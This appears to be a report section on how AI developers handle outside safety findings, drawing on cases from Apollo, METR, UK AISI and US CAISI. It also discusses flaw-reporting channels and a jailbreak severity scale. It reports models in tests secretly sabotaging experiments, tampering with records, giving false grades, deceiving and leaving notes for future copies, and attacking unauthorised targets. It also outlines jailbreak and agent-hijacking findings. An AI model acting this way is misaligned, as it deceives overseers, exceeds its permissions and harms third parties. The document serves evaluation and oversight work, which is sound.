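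In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and their lawyers discussed a legally binding agreement to test each other's models again (The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*). According to a Chinese summary of that story, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, each company would have had access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data. According to Ehsan (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, the deal reached the contract stage and then collapsed. In mid-September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety problems, a looser commitment than a contract to test models (Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026)).

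The collapse suggests that at least one company thought a second exchange wasn't worth the difficulties. Neither company necessarily distrusted the other's findings, since a contract between competitors raises legal and commercial problems. The proposed terms would also have limited what the tests could achieve, because findings about a model already on sale come too late to delay its release.

### Tests that nobody requested

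Anthropic has also tested competitors' models without any exchange. In June 2025 it published a study in which models from across the industry, including its own, took harmful actions in fictional scenarios involving blackmail, corporate espionage and murder. A follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), notes that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests, but mentions no response from any other developer.

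This could mean that companies act on their own staff's findings and ignore a rival's. It could also mean that every company fixed its models but only Anthropic announced the result, since other developers have little reason to advertise that a competitor found a fault in their model. Or researchers working with Anthropic may have known more about its fixes.

The follow-up gave them several reasons to respond. It covered 14 models from six developers, with 20 runs per model in most scenarios. In one scenario, a model working for an AI company objected to an experiment, and the managers overruled it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of its 20 runs. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, took one secret action in 20 runs, and the other ten models took none in 200 runs. In another scenario, a company founder asked for help hiding a suspicious payment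 to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 runs, xAI's Grok 4.3 in 19, and Claude Opus 4.8 in one.

Google could reasonably give the sabotage result less weight than it seems to deserve. Lynch and colleagues had refined the scenario partly against Gemini 3.1 Pro, and they warn that other models might fail in a version designed for them. Gemini wrote in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in a test. Twenty runs is also a small sample, so the 95% confidence interval for Gemini's rate of secret sabotage is wide, from about 34% to 74%. A model with no sabotage in 20 runs could still have a true rate as high as 16%.

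These objections apply to ranking the companies, but they don't account for the 11 runs. The researchers published all the transcripts, so Google can read them.

A commercial motive is a weak reason to dismiss the study, since it also reports poor results for Claude. The researchers asked models to grade whether another model had obeyed its instructions, and told them that an honest grade would help train away an ethical refusal. Anthropic's Mythos Preview gave a false grade in 85.6% of calls, compared with 11.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 1.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The choice of examples in this test worked against Claude, because the refusals concerned causes that Claude models tend to defend.

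Lynch and colleagues propose fixed, shared versions of these scenarios that don't favour any developer. Anyone could then test a company's later models to see whether it had dealt with a problem, even if the company never replied.

### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4

Hired evaluators can see a model early enough for a finding to stop its release. In 2025 Anthropic hired Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, to examine an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic published the results in the model's system card, the safety report released with it.

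In Apollo's tests, the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model Apollo had studied. It sometimes tried to write self-spreading software, forge legal documents and leave hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice and that the snapshot wasn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Apollo still wrote that "we advise against deploying this model either internally or externally".

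Anthropic replied that Apollo's findings largely matched what its own staff had seen. It attributed most of the behaviour to the snapshot's known fault of obeying harmful system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). In most of its tests, Apollo told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and some tests used unconvincing details such as a firm named SocialMedia Co. Anthropic therefore doubted that the tests measured the absolute risk well, but it called the increase in deception over an earlier Claude model highly concerning.

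While investigating the wider fault, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out the only training dataset containing harmful system prompts. It had to make several other changes to the training to restore good behaviour. Anthropic reported that the final model very rarely followed such prompts, and released it on 22 May 2025.

Anthropic acknowledged that it had no results from Apollo's tests for the final model when it made that decision. It relied on its own tests of similar scenarios to conclude that the model now behaved roughly like others on the market. This is the weakest part of its response, because an outside evaluator had advised against release and the company that wanted to release the model decided by itself that it had solved the problem. Apollo already had the tests, so repeating them would have taken much less work than creating them.

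OpenAI's tests that summer partly filled the gap. OpenAI ran 13 deception scenarios, which it had designed with Apollo, on the released Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and found almost no overall difference between its own models and Anthropic's. This somewhat supports Anthropic's judgement. However, these were different tests, OpenAI had developed most of them against its own smaller models, and Opus 4 with reasoning on was among the weaker performers.

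This case is close to a matched comparison, because Anthropic's staff and Apollo found the same fault in the same snapshot. But one set of fixes dealt with both findings, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the company would have done as much if only Apollo, or only its own staff, had reported the fault. Anthropic's account of the tests also doesn't give the date of Apollo's advice, so outsiders can't work out how quickly the company acted on it.

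### METR's disagreement with Anthropic

METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI models can do, has reviewed Anthropic's own arguments about risk. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published METR's review in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, alongside a review by Anthropic's staff. Because an insider and an outsider judged the same document, comparing their reviews is an unusually fair way to look for source discounting. As with Chromium's flaws, experts could rate the objections without knowing who raised them, and researchers could then count how many of each reviewer's strong objections Anthropic acted on.

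METR's later reviews were more critical. In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of enabling a catastrophe through sabotage, but thought Anthropic's tests might miss bad behaviour if the model recognised that it was being tested. METR had also noticed some minor misbehaviour that the tests had not caught.

In May it published a stronger disagreement. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research, and had based this mainly on a survey of 16 of its employees. Anthropic asked them whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Five at first gave answers other than "unlikely". After staff followed up with them, Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

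METR obtained further details and found that one of the five had never answered the question. It also objected that the most reassuring option, "unlikely", was defined as less than a 50% chance, so an employee who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 1%. METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion on the evidence presented. It agreed only because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in a key field.

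METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) shows which objections METR expected Anthropic's revisions to resolve. METR began the review on 6 March, sent a list of objections on 25 March, and sent a draft on 14 April. It then prepared a second version to reflect the revisions it expected from Anthropic. That version dropped the objection about the miscounted answer and one minor point, but kept four objections that METR rated significant and three minor ones.

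So METR's finding was likely to produce a correction, but only a small one. Some problems remained because Anthropic could not change the survey's options afterwards. But it could have added the argument METR thought was missing, explaining why trouble would appear in AI research before it appeared in more dangerous fields such as biology. Since METR accepted the conclusion, Anthropic could reasonably have left these improvements for its next report. The review also came too late to affect the release, because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for months.

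### Why citations are weak evidence

Another way to look for source discounting is to check whether companies' research papers cite other companies more than they cite universities and independent groups. Even a large imbalance would be hard to interpret, because it could reflect the topics companies study. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies write 40% of all AI safety papers but 60% of those on safeguards for very large models, which few universities can afford to train. A company team that works only on those safeguards and chooses its references fairly would cite companies 60% of the time, and would appear biased by 20 percentage points when compared with the field as a whole.

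Citations are also a poor guide to safety decisions. Researchers cite papers to explain a method or give credit, and a manager deciding on a release may never read those papers. In the Opus 4 system card, Anthropic cited two earlier papers to explain Apollo's methods, but those citations don't show how much Apollo's advice affected the decision to release the model. Engineers can also fix a flaw without citing the outsider who reported it.

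### Why invited findings are better received

When a company invites an outside evaluation, someone there expects the report, knows who should read it and has agreed that the subject is in scope. Many uninvited reports fail because they lack these advantages. But companies invite people whose competence they already trust, so invited evaluators may be well received because of their reputation rather than the invitation. OpenAI's courtesy towards Anthropic is therefore a poor guide to how it would treat an unknown researcher with the same results.

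Access also makes the findings better. Someone reading only Anthropic's risk report could have criticised its survey of 16 people, but METR found the miscounted answer only because Anthropic had shared more about the survey. The difference in how developers receive findings may partly be a fair response to stronger evidence.

A promise to publish findings gives a developer reason to answer them, and Project Zero's deadlines suggest that this can work even when the developer didn't invite the scrutiny. The prospect of publication can also produce politeness that means little. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each knew that the other was about to publish a report on its models, so both had a reason to be gracious. All three advantages were present in that exchange, so it doesn't show which mattered most.

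The published cases are probably more favourable to developers than the typical case, because companies that never hire an evaluator, or keep the advice private, can't be studied this way. Fortune (2025) noted that critics had faulted Google and OpenAI for late or missing safety reports in the months before Anthropic released Opus 4. Anthropic may appear so often here because it discloses more than other developers, including advice that makes it look bad.

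Disclosure still depends on Anthropic's own choices. Under the terms of METR's May review, Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing and METR hopes to end the veto. METR was free to say throughout that it was carrying out the review, which gave some protection because people would have noticed if the review had never appeared. Zvi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust that helps govern the company could have requested an outside review for its August 2026 risk report but had not done so.

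Both companies are expanding their work with outside evaluators, but *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports continuing doubts about the field's independence. An evaluator that needs a developer's permission to see the next model has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one. Apollo's advice was blunt, so evaluators don't always give in to this pressure. When they do, the developer may appear to accept everything the evaluator reports, because the evaluator left out whatever the developer would have resisted.

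## Findings from government institutes at home and abroad

Government testers have an official standing that private evaluators lack. Two of them, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), publish findings on the leading models. CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards. American developers have fixed flaws that both institutes found, so they do not reject findings merely because a foreign government produced them. It is less clear how developers respond when an institute's findings contradict their own tests, or when the institute belongs to a rival country.

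### What the institutes can ask for

The British government founded AISI in 2023. By AISI's own count, it studied more than 30 leading systems in its first two years. CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute and is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to new models before and after their public release, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). NIST said the American institute would work closely with the British one to suggest safety improvements. By the end of that year, the two had jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

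Both companies describe these arrangements as voluntary. An institute can therefore report a flaw but can't order a fix, and a developer could presumably end its access. CAISI has some indirect leverage, since its parent department issued the order that took Fable 5 offline. AISI has much less leverage over companies based in California.

CAISI helps American developers and also evaluates their Chinese competitors. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* lists among CAISI's tasks looking for security flaws and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI systems.

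### Flaws that OpenAI and Anthropic fixed

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of flaws the two institutes found. The fastest fix was to ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer and visits websites for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), early access helped CAISI's team understand the product's design, and the team later attacked the released version. It found two security flaws that could let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed both flaws within one business day.

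CAISI's team at first thought the flaws were useless to attackers because other protections stood in the way. It then combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent, which worked about half the time. If an unknown researcher had reported the two flaws without the hijacking attack, OpenAI would have had good reason to rate them as minor, since CAISI's own experts had initially done the same. Access helped CAISI produce stronger evidence, as it had helped METR.

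OpenAI fixed the flaws in ChatGPT Agent in one day, far less time than most vendors needed to fix flaws reported by Project Zero. But OpenAI runs ChatGPT Agent on its own servers, so it didn't have to distribute an update to users' devices.

AISI's work with OpenAI took longer. From May 2025, AISI looked for universal jailbreaks that would defeat OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased versions of the safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. The two teams met about once a week. AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded by changing the product, changing how it enforced its policies, or retraining its classifiers, but it did not say whether every report led to a change.

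Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar access for both institutes, including the scores its classifiers gave each attempted attack. Anthropic does not say which institute found which flaw.

| Found by | Flaw | Company's response | Time to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Two flaws that let an attacker take over a ChatGPT Agent session | Fixed both | One business day |
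| AISI | More than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's biological safeguards | Changed products, enforcement and classifiers | Unpublished |
| CAISI or AISI | False claims of human review that got past Anthropic's classifiers | Patched | Unpublished |
| CAISI or AISI | A universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges with a code | Redesigned the safeguards | Unpublished |
| CAISI or AISI | A universal jailbreak that an automated system had refined | Still working on it in September 2025 | – |

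Anthropic's redesign is the most impressive response in the table. The company restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack, when it could have closed the report by blocking only that particular code.

These accounts come from the companies, which gain from appearing cooperative. OpenAI has argued for a single national safety regime with a stronger CAISI and federally led testing of advanced models, so it benefits if its work with CAISI looks productive. Both institutes endorsed the accounts. NIST (2025) credited CAISI's research with "concrete security improvements", and AISI sent its readers to the companies' posts. The companies therefore probably didn't invent the fixes, but they could have left out findings they declined to act on.

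OpenAI's fix times can't show whether it favours its own government, because CAISI found ordinary software flaws while AISI found weaknesses in safeguards. The access OpenAI gave AISI is better evidence, since a company that distrusted a foreign institute would hardly have given it models with the guardrails removed. But Britain is a close ally of the United States, and OpenAI wrote of working with "allied governments", so other countries' institutes might not get the same access.

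### OpenAI's "Critical" rating came first

AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. AISI had spent five months building the network and had left no deliberate way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median cost of $429, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models reach its "Critical" level of cyber capability.

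OpenAI had reached that view about GPT-6 Astra months earlier. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on its internal tests, it could not rule out a Critical rating and would work with government agencies on further tests. It gave Astra the rating on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026). By then the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

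It is less clear whether OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra before seeing AISI's results. AISI tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November, shortly before OpenAI launched the model with a Critical rating, so OpenAI may have seen the results first. But it had already rated the previous model Critical and could hardly have rated a more capable successor lower. A company that ignored every outsider would also have rated both models Critical, so the agreement between OpenAI's ratings and AISI's findings is almost no evidence that OpenAI listens to AISI.

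AISI's result added evidence on a different kind of attack. A model meets OpenAI's definition of Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from a general instruction. OpenAI's published evidence mostly concerned the first condition, and Zero Energy is closer to the second.

If OpenAI had been trying to defend a lower rating, it could have disputed the result on two grounds. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a configuration mistake had given the models extra access at the start.

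### When AISI contradicted OpenAI's own tests

Another AISI finding is a better test of OpenAI's openness to outside evidence, because OpenAI's staff had reached the opposite conclusion about whether GPT-6 Astra attacks only the targets it has permission to attack.

AISI had recently seen models break this rule in one of its own tests. In July 2026, AI agents that were supposed to attack a simulated network also acted against real people and organisations. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported 19 such actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI noticed the activity on 28 July and told OpenAI on 3 August. OpenAI (2026) published an account the next day and accepted that GPT-5.6 Sol had taken two of the actions. It also noted that AISI had not told the agents how they could use the internet, which AISI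 itself considered a possible cause.

OpenAI's prompt reply is weaker evidence of openness than it looks, because AISI announced the incident the same day and OpenAI would have had to answer questions anyway. OpenAI also promised to review how it handles outside testers' requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. The review could make tests safer, but it could also reduce testers' access.

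AISI then built a new test of this behaviour and ran it on GPT-6 Astra before release. AISI gave the model a difficult security exercise in a simulated setting where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In some runs, Astra wrote malicious code for an unrelated software project and created fake identities to persuade the project's developers to accept it. Other AI models simulated everything Astra interacted with, so no real project was harmed.

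OpenAI's staff had run a similar test, in which they placed a tempting but forbidden target beside very difficult exercises and counted how often a model tried to attack it. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) gives AISI's figures for the same two models.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: attempts on a forbidden target | 56% | 0% |
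| AISI: complete attacks on an outside software project | 6.3% | 29.2% |

OpenAI concluded that Astra was much better than its predecessor at staying within its permitted scope. In AISI's scenarios it was much worse.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, describes AISI's finding at length. It also gives earlier figures of 60 attacks in 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access and 2 in 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. But most readers see only the summary. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI wrote that Astra was stronger at "staying within its authorized scope" and did not mention AISI's result.

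There are respectable reasons for leaving it out. Astra often considered that the setting might be a simulation, and it may have attacked only because it believed nothing was real, a problem AISI itself raised. Astra also obeyed the clearer instructions almost every time, which partly fits OpenAI's claim, although it still carried out 4 attacks in 49 runs of the ten scenarios most likely to provoke one. And OpenAI may not have known at launch that the older model had done better. AISI published that comparison on 28 September in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026).

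However, OpenAI's tests have the same weakness. In OpenAI's simulation of ordinary coding work, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If suspicion of being tested can explain Astra's attacks in AISI's scenarios, it can also explain its good behaviour in OpenAI's. On 9 September OpenAI added a warning to the card that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

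In the summary, OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's reasoning has become harder to monitor, so a preference for good news alone may not explain why it left out the attacks on outside projects. OpenAI's own staff had found the monitoring problem, while only AISI had found the attacks. Discounting outsiders' findings would produce this pattern, but two findings in one document are thin evidence. AISI had also found signs of the monitoring problem, which may have made that problem harder to leave out.

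None of this shows that OpenAI was wrong to release the model. AISI had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such attacks, and OpenAI had added monitoring that can stop a model from taking unauthorised actions.

A developer can also weaken an outside finding by giving the tester too little time. AISI could not complete part of its work on monitoring Astra and warned that limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis. In its long cyber tests, up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing. To its credit, OpenAI published these complaints, but a company that sets a short testing period can later truthfully describe the results as preliminary.

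### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI can test the main Chinese models without permission because DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi, publish their models' weights for anyone to download and run. In September 2025, CAISI released results comparing three DeepSeek models with three OpenAI models and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 sets of tests.

The security results were the most serious. DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. That ratio is hard to interpret without the underlying rates, which could be 12% and 1% or 60% and 5%.

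The announcement mixed these results with national rivalry. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous. CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American ones. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quotes a reaction that the evaluation "confirms what people have long warned", as if the tests were mainly useful for supporting an existing opinion.

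A DeepSeek engineer who read this could reasonably have suspected CAISI's motives, but could still have checked the jailbreak figure by trying common jailbreaks on the company's model.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* followed in December 2025. CAISI called Kimi the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. The results are more mixed than that summary. Kimi scored 50.5% on one set of cyber tasks, compared with DeepSeek's 36.7%. On another set, both scored 40%, far below GPT-5's 73.5%. Kimi scored 93.1% in one mathematics contest, higher than every American model in the comparison.

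### An eight-month gap or a two-month gap

In 2026 CAISI rated a Chinese model lower than its developer had. According to DeepSeek's own figures, its V4 Pro model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months earlier. CAISI put the model level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old, in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published by NIST on 1 May.

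Most of this disagreement seems to come from the choice of tests. The table shows CAISI's scores for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Opus 4.6.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 91% | 90% | 1 point |
| Programming, public (SWE-Bench Verified) | 79% | 74% | 5 points |
| Cyber tasks that CAISI selected | 46% | 32% | 14 points |
| Programming, non-public (PortBench) | 60% | 44% | 16 points |
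| Abstract reasoning, mostly unpublished (ARC-AGI-2) | 63% | 46% | 17 points |

DeepSeek nearly matched Opus 4.6 on well-known public tests but fell behind on tests that developers could not have prepared for. One explanation is that its training material contained public questions or close copies of them. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, so it could not have picked the ones where DeepSeek did worst. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on the science questions to check that it was running the model properly.

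CAISI combined the results into a single scale on which 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999, so on a task that DeepSeek had an even chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would have about a 75% chance. DeepSeek could dispute this method without doubting CAISI's honesty. CAISI gave equal weight to each of five fields, so a single test of abstract reasoning could count for as much as three mathematics contests, in which DeepSeek did nearly as well as the best American model.

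Other results make it harder to dismiss CAISI as a propagandist. In 2025 it reported that GPT-5 mini cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. But in 2026 it reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests, which did not suit the message that American AI dominates. Britain's AISI also found that leading Chinese open-weight models, including V4 Pro, trailed the best closed models by four to seven months in cyber skills. That gap is smaller than the eight months CAISI reported, but AISI measured only cyber skills. In a joint assessment in July 2026, the two institutes found that Kimi K3 also trailed the leading American models on cyber tasks.

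### Foreign origin and other reasons for distrust

OpenAI's relationship with AISI and DeepSeek's with CAISI are both international, but they otherwise differ greatly. OpenAI invited AISI, which belongs to an allied government, met its staff weekly and shared unreleased systems with it. CAISI tested DeepSeek's models under orders to assess a rival country's technology, and a cabinet member announced the results. If DeepSeek responded less warmly than OpenAI, nationality would be only one of several possible explanations.

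Lack of contact could matter as much as distrust. OpenAI's engineers could ask AISI how an attack worked and send back a fixed version for it to test again. A developer that learns about a flaw from a foreign government's press release can't easily do either, and it may suspect that any reply will become part of a political argument.

CAISI's political motive, like a rival's commercial one, is a reason to check its results, but not to ignore those that a developer has reproduced. The motive also matters more for some results than others. It is fairly easy to judge from a model's answer whether it gave instructions for a crime, but testers have much more discretion in deciding what counts as a misleading political narrative.

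If DeepSeek did not fix the jailbreak problem, that would be weak evidence that it had discounted the finding. A developer can't change copies of a model's weights that people have already downloaded, so even a company that fully accepted CAISI's result could improve only its later models. Outsiders could check for such an improvement by repeating the 2025 jailbreak and hijacking tests on V4 Pro, but CAISI's report on that model covers only capability and cost.

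## Intake processes that could correct the bias

Telling reviewers to be fairer to outsiders probably wouldn't change much, because staff at hosting companies already believe they judge security warnings by the evidence. A developer can instead change its intake process so that a reviewer's opinion of the sender matters less. Disclosure deadlines, which have been used in software security for more than a decade, have the best record. Outside coordinators, safe harbours and appeals are also established in software security, but for jailbreaks they are mostly new or only proposed. The evidence for hiding the reporter's identity is indirect.

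### Fixed disclosure deadlines

A researcher who sets a deadline tells the vendor when they will publish the details of a flaw, whether or not it has been fixed. The vendor can still doubt the report, but ignoring it becomes risky. Deadlines therefore lead to more replies and faster fixes, even if the vendor's staff never come to trust the researcher.

For over a decade before Project Zero adopted deadlines, its researchers let vendors decide when to publish. According to Project Zero, many flaws took more than six months to fix and some were never fixed. Between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 96.9% of 1,927 flaws within the deadline or its short extension. One vendor responded 40% faster over a seven-year period, and another released security updates twice as often. The change is large, though these figures come from a team that favours deadlines, and vendors may have had other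 reasons to improve.

Project Zero also publishes reports that a vendor refuses to act on, with its own assessment of the vendor's response. It found that vendors then examined its reports much more carefully, though it gives no figures. This practice could reduce source discounting, because a reviewer who knows that other experts will read a rejection has a reason to study the report first.

Disclosure deadlines are harder to use for jailbreaks. Project Zero argues that publishing an unfixed flaw barely helps attackers, since a single flaw is usually one part of an attack and the rest takes skill to build. But a jailbreak may be a piece of text that anyone can paste into a chat window. If a universal jailbreak for weapons questions is still unfixed on day 90, publishing it could do more harm than the developer's delay.

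A researcher could instead keep the method secret and announce only that the jailbreak exists and when the developer learned of it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want non-disclosure agreements to allow a general account like this after a fix or a reasonable waiting period. An account like this would put less pressure on the developer, because readers couldn't check the claim.

AI companies set terms for handling the flaws they report to others. Anthropic has a policy with timelines for flaws it finds in other organisations' software, and it tries to agree on a manageable pace before sending a project many reports. It could accept similar timelines for reports about Claude.

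### Triage by an outside body

If a researcher can't safely publish the evidence for a finding, a trusted third party can examine it privately and vouch for it, as CERT/CC has long done for software. The third party also gives researchers somewhere to send findings when the developer has no channel for receiving them, and the developer then hears from an organisation it knows instead of a stranger.

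*In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by 34 authors led by Shayne Longpre, proposed a similar centre for AI flaws. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, summarises the plan. Researchers would fill in a standard report giving the system, the time, a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the policy it violates. For harmful output, they would also state how often it appears, so that an engineer knows how many attempts to make before doubting the report. The centre would send the report to every affected company, set a publication date and help to settle requests for more time.

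Parts of this plan now exist as FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool. To design it, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (*FLARE-AI*, 2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. The systems' forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields. Developers said they needed to know a model's version and how the reporter had accessed it, but most forms asked only for the model's name. Some outside reports may therefore look weak because the developer's own form didn't ask for these details.

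People reporting a flaw through FLARE-AI first answer three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. They then complete between six and 30 fields, depending on how much they have to report. The tool turns their answers into a machine-readable report, which they can download or send to several organisations at once.

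Outsiders could report their findings to CERT/CC. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes how CERT/CC staff review each report and, if they think it is warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also publish identifiers and notes about a flaw, so a developer can't keep it quiet by not answering.

There is little evidence yet of FLARE-AI in use. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) released it on 1 July in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations, and they invited readers to send a first test report. Security researchers had tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had previously found, which helped improve the form. Longpre and colleagues left it to future work to measure whether the tool increases reporting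 or speeds up triage.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearinghouse with more power. It would:

- accept reports all year from people whose identity it had checked;
- grade their severity on a standard scale, with help from outside specialists;
- tell all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited period of secrecy;
- later help researchers to publish, pay them from a fund supported by developers, and release statistics.

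The main difference from FLARE-AI is that the clearinghouse would grade the severity of flaws. A developer could still disagree with a grade, but it would no longer be the only judge of a flaw that embarrasses it. However, developers would pay for the bounties and might threaten to withdraw the money if they disliked the grades.

The best evidence for outside checking is indirect. Software maintainers fixed a much larger share of Anthropic's findings when a separate firm had reviewed them first, although the two groups of reports differed in other ways. An outside body may agree with the developer, as CERT/CC did when it gave a set of jailbreaks a low rating.

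A clearinghouse that accepts reports about every developer could easily become overloaded, because it would also receive all the invalid ones. At a forum held by the CVE Program (2026), which maintains the public catalogue of software flaws, participants described growing pressure on triage and validation as AI tools produce more reports.

Keeping reports secret is another difficulty. Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with third parties, because it has seen such arrangements increase the risk of leaks and slow fixes. A collection of working jailbreaks for weapons questions would be very attractive to thieves. FLARE-AI avoids this risk by storing only the reports users choose to send, but a clearinghouse that grades jailbreaks and coordinates fixes would have to keep reports for a while.

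### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

An outside grader needs a scale that developers accept, and the dispute over Amazon's report showed that none existed. In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its five levels run from CJS-0, called Informational, through Low, Medium and High to CJS-4, called Critical, and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

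A reviewer scores a jailbreak on four criteria and adds up the scores. Suppose a researcher reports that disguising requests as code review makes a model write working attacks on websites. The table shows scores for this invented report, assuming each criterion is scored from 0 to 4.

| Criterion | What earns a high score | The invented report | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Expert-level output, or a great saving of an expert's time | Saves a skilled attacker several days, and other public tools mostly fail | 3 |
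| Breadth | The technique works for many targets or kinds of attack | Works on a few kinds of website flaw | 2 |
| Ease of weaponization | Little effort or skill with language models | Takes about 20 attempts and careful prompting | 1 |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find | Took months to find, and only the developer knows | 0 |

The reviewer scores capability gain first, because a zero there ends the process and makes the finding Informational. The jailbreak scores above zero, so the reviewer continues and reaches a total of 6. The jailbreak would be rated Medium if, for example, 1–4 points meant Low, 5–8 Medium, 9–12 High and 13–16 Critical.

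The reviewer can then raise the level but not lower it. They might raise it because the developer can't block the technique soon, or because an attacker could combine it with other known weaknesses. This rule prevents a manager from overriding an inconvenient score at the end, but it doesn't stop a reviewer from scoring the criteria too low. If the reviewer gave capability gain a 2 and breadth a 1, the total would fall to 4 and the jailbreak would be rated Low.

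Such differences are likely even without bias, since people who use CVSS often disagree with their own earlier ratings. Published criteria help mainly because a researcher who disagrees with a rating can identify the disputed score and send evidence about it.

If the researcher posted the technique online, its discoverability score would rise from 0 to 4 and the total from 6 to 10, making the jailbreak High. The higher rating is reasonable as a measure of urgency, because more attackers could then use the technique. But it also means that a researcher who thinks a rating is too low can raise it by publishing.

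The draft also scores discoverability as zero when a "trusted reporter" keeps the technique confidential. An unknown researcher's finding could therefore score higher than an identical one from a trusted firm, which is the opposite of source discounting.

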